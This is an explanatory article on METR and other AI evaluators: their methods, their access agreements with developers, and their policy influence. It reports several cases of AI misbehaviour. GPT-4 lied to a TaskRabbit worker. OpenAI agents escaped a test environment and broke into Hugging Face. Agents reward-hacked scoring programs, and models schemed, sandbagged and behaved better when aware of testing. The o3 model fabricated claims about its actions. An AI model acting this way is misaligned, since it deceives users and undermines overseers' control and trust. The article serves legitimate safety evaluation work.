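# How METR and other civil society organisations influence AI safety standards and independent evaluation

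## Who the evaluators and advocacy groups are and where they came from

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI systems and publishes its findings. It belongs to a small group of organisations, outside both government and the AI companies, that try to change how those companies build and release their models. Some run experiments, while others grade companies, draft bills, brief legislators or sue. None has legal power over developers, so their influence depends on expertise, public attention and, especially for the evaluators, what the companies agree to show them.

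METR is a civil society organisation, which means it is neither part of government nor run for profit. Research non-profits, campaign groups and charities also fall into this category. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile of METR, describes the organisation's best-known example. METR hired expert programmers to do a set of software tasks, timed them, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that work through a job on a computer by themselves. An evaluation is third-party when the organisation running it neither built the system nor belongs to its developer. One example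 is METR's test of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its assessments, labels "No company involvement".

An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, with enough access to verify them. In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors.

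*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's 2023 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits. The testers had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to share their findings outside the companies, and neither company had formally committed to letting the findings affect a release. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and they never had access to the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant to the test.

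Outside audits of software predate these companies' chatbots. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out methods that borrowed from field experiments in which matched testers applied for the same home or job to expose discrimination. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three commercial gender classifiers and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They could do this without the companies' permission, which they would have needed for an unreleased model, because the products were already on sale.

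### Evaluators, researchers, raters and campaigners

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio test models directly. METR focuses on agents that work for long periods without supervision. Apollo became known for its work on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal its users did not intend. Apollo says it tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024 and published the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. Transluce, which launched as a non-profit in 2024, builds tools for inspecting what models do and why. SecureBio, which also began as a non-profit, tests whether models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

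Not every evaluator is a non-profit. In January 2026 Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because it expected the market for its research and testing to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. It took money from investors and set up a product team, which is working first on software for monitoring AI coding agents.

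To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. If the board grows to six seats, the sixth will carry the same mandate. If the board decides by ordinary majority, the other two directors can outvote the mission director. Apollo is still a third-party evaluator but is no longer a civil society organisation. It wants to sell safety products to companies at the frontier of AI agents, which would include the developers whose models it tests.

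The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) described the project as a small research non-profit and guessed that there is a 50% chance AI systems will be doing the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Groups like his study where the technology is heading, or how people might keep control of it, and don't necessarily test each new model. Redwood Research, another such group, works on methods for containing AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

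Groups that publish ratings work largely from documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, compiles an index that grades AI companies on safety, and it publishes the evidence sheets behind the grades. For example, *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) records that the size of the cap on investors' returns under OpenAI's capped-profit structure was "not transparent". The institute also campaigns. In March 2023 it organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This campaigning is a reason to check its grades against the published evidence.

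Other campaign and policy groups run few or no tests on frontier models. Encode, which Sneha Revanur started as a student in 2020, lobbies for AI laws in the United States. The AI Now Institute, a New York charity that grew out of a 2016 symposium on AI's social effects, studies the concentration of power in the technology industry. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, took that concern to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, testifying about the industry's risks to the economy and the public, whether or not there is an AI bubble (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which the charitable Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, researches how AI affects people and how governments might regulate it.

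These groups have different concerns. AI Now grew out of worries about labour, inequality and corporate power, while METR and the Future of Life Institute are worried in large part that people could lose control of very capable systems. Both sides want outsiders to see more of what the companies do, but they would often look for different things.

### Governments, the industry's own body and consultants

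Governments also test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. The 2025 change also altered its mission: the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, presented the new centre as a break with regulation and a means of enhancing American innovation. A government institute can draw on public money and the state's security expertise, but a new administration can redirect it, as happened in the US in 2025.

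METR says it partners with the British institute, belongs to the American institute's consortium and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models.

The Frontier Model Forum represents AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 to share safety practices with one another. It also sends witnesses to Congress. In June, its executive director told a House subcommittee that understanding AI's effect on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure had become increasingly important (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Because the Forum is an association of developers, it cannot act as a third party in relation to its members.

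Consultancies have also entered the field. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture is a third party by the plain definition, since it neither built the models nor belongs to Anthropic, but whether it is independent is harder to judge.

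### How METR began and what it does now

METR started as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in April 2021 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and joined ARC to start the team, then called ARC Evals, which would test what advanced models could do and whether that was dangerous.

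The group became known in March 2023 through its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Its researchers examined whether either model could copy itself, acquire resources and become hard to shut down, and concluded that the versions they tested did not appear able to. This conclusion got less attention than an incident in which GPT-4, under the researchers' supervision, hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision.

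According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR on 4 December. In the week after the September announcement, it published its proposal for the safety policies that many developers later adopted. Because the separation was slow, accounts of METR's age differ. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* dates it from 2022, when Barnes's team formed, while The Star gives 2023. In April 2026 it still had only about 30 people, in a Berkeley office shared with other AI safety groups.

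METR now describes its task as studying the leading AI agents to find out whether the companies that build them are heading towards a loss of control. Its stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, the risks that follow and how well the countermeasures work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". For most of its history it measured capabilities, but it has since begun to study whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them if they did.

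According to a footnote to its mission statement, METR used to list the discovery of new cybersecurity exploits among the things that AI systems would probably do at some point. It removed the item because AI systems can now do this.

METR conducts its own measurement research and evaluates particular models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. It also reviews the documents in which developers argue that their risks are acceptable. Its latest review of an Anthropic risk report appeared on 5 November 2026. METR investigates incidents as well, such as one in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

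### Studying risk and campaigning about it

That break-in led most of these types of organisation to take up the same subject within two days. On 29 September 2026 the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had violated the state's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On the same day the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute that says it fights for its policies "in Congress and the courts", published advice to legislators. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to examine systemic failures with a view to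 regulation.

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, stressed that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter also urged the government and the companies to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, while the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, pressed for strict liability.

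A campaign group gathers evidence and allies for an outcome it already wants, while a research group is supposed to start from a question and publish the answer even when it is unwelcome. METR places itself on the research side. It sees a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication (METR, 2025), but says that it generally puts accuracy and rigour first, even when this reduces its influence.

One good test of that claim is a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Many of METR's researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and feared the world was unprepared, so the finding was awkward for them.

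METR's researchers considered giving their main chart a title about developers overestimating the speedup from AI. The evidence for the overestimate was statistically stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, but they led with the slowdown because they had measured it and it seemed at odds with their earlier research. Barnes told TIME (*Beth Barnes*, 2026) that this willingness to publish evidence pointing in different directions is among the things she is proudest of.

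One trial cannot establish an organisation's habits, and METR is not neutral about everything. Its choice of subject reflects a belief that losing control of AI is a real possibility, and it has sent recommendations to American agencies since 2023. A sceptic can fairly say that a group that looks only for catastrophic risks will mostly report catastrophic risks. The productivity study is evidence of how METR handles its results, but much weaker evidence of how it chooses its questions.

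### The developer holds the evidence

Even a careful evaluator can assess only what it has access to. *Featured Research* lists 22 METR assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, of which 19 were partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families whose developers had published the weights, the numerical values that let anyone with enough computing power run a model. The weights of most leading American models are not public, so outsiders can test those models before release only by arrangement with the company.

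The more serious questions concern the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about theirs for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that those agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be hard to stop. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from the public versions of the models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after the report appeared.

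An AI developer holds the logs, training records and unreleased models, and has a commercial interest in what they show. The public has a larger stake in the findings but cannot check them, so it needs someone other than the developer to judge the evidence. At present, the developer largely decides who does this and how much they may see.

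## What evaluators measure and the expertise it takes

An evaluator who gets access to a model still has to decide what to measure. New models tend to master each benchmark, or standard set of test questions, soon after it appears, and evaluators cannot compare scores on the old benchmark with scores on its replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this as the problem METR set out to solve. METR rated every task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts very easy and very hard tests on one scale.

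METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It reflects the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results.

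The time a task takes people is a good predictor of how hard it is for models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models at the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks from three sets. The shortest are 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each of which takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST contains longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench contains research engineering problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours.

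Each task has to make sense without background knowledge of a project, and a computer has to be able to score the result. The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, since each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

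METR then pays people to do the tasks to get a human baseline. The contractors are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can.

For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean would be two hours and the ordinary average two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own checks of the task.

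Preparing the model takes a different kind of skill. A language model can't operate a computer without a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds back the results of its actions. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If an evaluator does this badly, the model will look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

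METR does its elicitation on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It keeps a larger test set for measurement, to avoid adjusting the scaffold to suit the tasks it scores.

The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Earlier models made around eight attempts, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In theory, all the runs, about 1,000 in total, take a day, but an evaluation usually lasts at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and tasks need repair.

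Some successful runs are reward hacks, in which the agent gets the score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. METR searches for these with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before settling the scores. METR can count a hacked run as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it. In June 2026, METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust.

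A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, though the review found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results, which means METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it.

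Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are to base 2, so the formula measures task length in doublings. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability is one half.

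Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. Its 80% horizon is about 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes, so it would still fail one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

The curve also averages over tasks that suit a model and tasks that don't. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a failed task again may therefore produce another failure.

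### Where the measure stands

The 2025 paper put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models measured before, leaving out some that were no longer available and others that had been far from the frontier. According to the forum note *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

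On the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The shorter doubling times are what one would expect if progress had sped up, but the later periods contain fewer models, so each model has more influence on the result.

By then, the best models were completing nearly every task in the test. When an agent does this, its success curve crosses the 50% line at task lengths where the test has hardly any tasks, so small choices in the analysis can change the estimated time horizon a lot. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

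In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the suite had too few tasks of that length.

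METR released a harder test on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

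The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Such training is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

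### Objections to the time horizon

Many critics object that the tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Part of the evidence comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. They can all be scored automatically, none involve cooperating or competing with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

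METR accepts much of this. It says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas beyond software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the data for many of them were less robust. Horizons in these areas followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model's horizon on METR's software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do in other jobs.

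Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50% bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that reliability is the main weakness of these systems and that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address it. Claude Mythos Preview "broke" the chart only at that level, and at 80% the existing tasks still left plenty of room to measure it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours.

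METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The invented model above, for example, would have a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the measurement at 99% reliability, because even a perfect model would fail them. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, since the 50% and 80% trends resemble each other, but it hasn't shown this.

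The success rate that matters depends on what the measure is for. A company that wants an AI agent to do its accounts unchecked needs a rate far above 50%. But an agent trying to break into a computer system may need to succeed only once in many attempts, so for some dangers a 50% success rate is already worrying.

The human timings are another weak point. Witkin calls METR's sample of testers exceedingly small and biased towards its researchers' peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much the timings matter. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Including failed attempts increased the estimated time humans need for the tasks, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower the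 horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

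Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Some of the chart's past growth was therefore easier to achieve, since going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

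The most damaging evidence comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research work at around two hours, far below the working week reported for Astra on METR's tasks.

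Naam makes the comparison at 80% success and finds time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections of METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Those projections come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on a general capability index into a time horizon, not from METR's measurements. They also reflect the speed of METR's contractors, and an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times faster.

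METR has long said that its two-hour tasks would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and that a professional familiar with the project would probably need less. That explains part of the gap, but not the full factor of 33. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capability index.

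The time horizon is still useful for comparing models on a fixed kind of work, and its rapid growth still appears when the data are reanalysed. It is much less useful for judging what an agent can do in an office, though people often read it that way.

### The 2025 trial of AI coding tools

METR's trial with experienced software developers measured whether AI helped them with work they already had to do. METR recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

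Each developer worked under both conditions, so a difference in skill between two groups could not explain the result. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The economists METR asked predicted a 39% cut, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. METR instead measured a 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The result shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI is helping them, which is a problem for any company that measures its own progress by asking its staff. It applies to a few experts using the tools of early 2025 on code they knew extremely well, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down now.

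METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial were now 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. AI tools had become so popular that some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This made the results unreliable, and METR thought the true speedup was probably larger.

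By November, METR was asking the same question about a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the published version. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Researchers can't randomly assign a company to work without AI, so this disagreement is harder to settle than the one about the 16 developers.

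### Deception, biology and behaviour in use

A time horizon indicates what a model can do when it tries. Apollo Research studies scheming, which requires a different kind of test. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo built more than 180 situations in which a model could take covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI then trained its models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

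The improvement was probably smaller than it looks. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less common. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, as well as how it behaves. Otherwise, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass.

In experiments on detecting such behaviour, METR gave agents an HCAST task and a different side task. Another model, acting as a monitor, reviewed the agents' actions and flagged agents that were doing something extra. METR examined how detection changed with the relative strength of the agent and the monitor, and whether seeing the agent's reasoning helped the monitor. Such results can help a developer decide how strong, and how expensive, its monitoring needs to be.

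SecureBio needs people who know how a laboratory works. In 2025, its researchers and colleagues elsewhere published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

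That is a striking result for a model from early 2025. The test measures whether a model could supply some of the troubleshooting advice that people normally get from experienced colleagues, but it can't establish whether a beginner with that advice would carry out the experiment successfully.

Transluce studies what models do in conversation, including behaviour nobody thought to test for. When it examined a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025, it found that the model often claimed to have done things it couldn't have done, such as running code on its own laptop. When users challenged these claims, o3 frequently made up more details to defend them. Transluce used AI agents to start large numbers of conversations and software to search the transcripts for patterns, because a person reading a handful of chats could easily mistake each case for an isolated error.

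### Who uses the results

METR's time-horizon chart has reached the widest audience. The New York Times profile of METR describes AI companies competing over their scores and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, told the paper that the evaluations had been "hugely influential" and had reached audiences well beyond Silicon Valley. OpenAI and Google now publish their own agents' success rates by task length, which allowed Naam to compare agents' performance on real work with METR's chart.

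METR's time-horizon measure reaches governments through the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI capabilities and risks by independent experts, supported by more than 30 countries. Fox describes METR's chart as a key reference for the report in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. According to the report's 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is in line with METR's 80% horizons for models of late 2025, so the figure is more cautious than the 50% horizons that usually make the news.

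Public bodies and METR also share methods. METR now runs its time-horizon tests on Inspect, a free evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR in turn gives the European AI Office technical assistance on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

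## How an outside evaluation is arranged, run and published

METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the terms of the agreement largely determine how useful the result is. They set which version of the model METR sees and for how long, who answers its questions, and who must approve the text before it is published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR has disclosed enough about its own agreements to show how they have changed since 2023.

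### The 2023 pilots

In METR's informal pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, the testers never had the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged this in its system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The released version could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions the testers had used.

OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge GPT-4's risky capabilities until the testers had examined the final version and fine-tuned it themselves. The finding that GPT-4 did not appear able to copy itself and resist shutdown therefore applied to a weaker model than the one released to the public.

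METR later wrote that nobody should regard the pilots as audits, because of the secrecy, the limited access and the lack of any formal link to release decisions. It also said it didn't need to be an auditor. Its priority was to develop methods that a government, a company's own team or another outside group could use. METR thought third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements with developers, including commitments on access, but it had none at the time.

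### Agreeing on access and secrecy

When the two sides negotiate an evaluation, the developer wants to protect its model weights and training methods, and the evaluator wants to protect its test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this conflict in terms of sets. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information the evaluator needs from the owner. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if the information the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, P_E, also overlaps with the information the owner needs from the evaluator, R_M.

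An evaluator who wants to know the most harm a model could do needs a version without safeguards, which the developer has good reason not to share. An evaluator may also need to know what was in the training data. GPT-4 impressed people by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, but this is less remarkable if the training data included many similar drawings of animals.

Evaluators worry that a company can record test questions that pass through its servers. If the questions end up in training data, later scores will be too high. This is why o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the set its makers keep fully hidden. A company could also submit one version of a model for testing and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the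 company made it. Someone would still have to check that the company used the identifiers honestly.

METR has built much of its internal organisation around keeping developers' secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can use it or see its output. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. They learn, for instance, that even confirming METR does not have access to a model can reveal information.

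Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a company. Outside official statements, they should also avoid remarks such as "no company is close to having a system that can do this task." These rules make it easier for a company to hand over a model, but they also leave a researcher who sees something alarming with no informal way to warn people, which makes the terms on publication very important.

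The developer also controls the timetable. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. That same month, METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and that more elicitation might have produced higher scores. A short test can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that does nothing dangerous in three days may look safe only because the testers didn't find the right prompts or tools.

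### One review from first draft to publication

Later in 2025, METR and Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which METR's job was to criticise a risk report that Anthropic had written. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the AI itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the work went.

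On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft and marked the confidential passages it planned to redact before publication. Anthropic and METR discussed the draft in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic had chosen the claims and supplied most of the evidence, so METR had to find out what was missing.

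METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on. These included that nobody at Anthropic had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and that training had not quietly suppressed a dangerous capability. METR asked the company to let its employees see the answers, and then asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact staff privately. The interviewing provided only a very weak check on Anthropic's answers, because by the time of publication METR had spoken to just one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

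The written questions achieved more. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide those intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not verify everything this way and had to trust, for example, Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

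An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. The fixes improved Anthropic's risk report, but they also meant that the public never saw its weaker original argument.

METR also assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they hid anything that affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable on the whole. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

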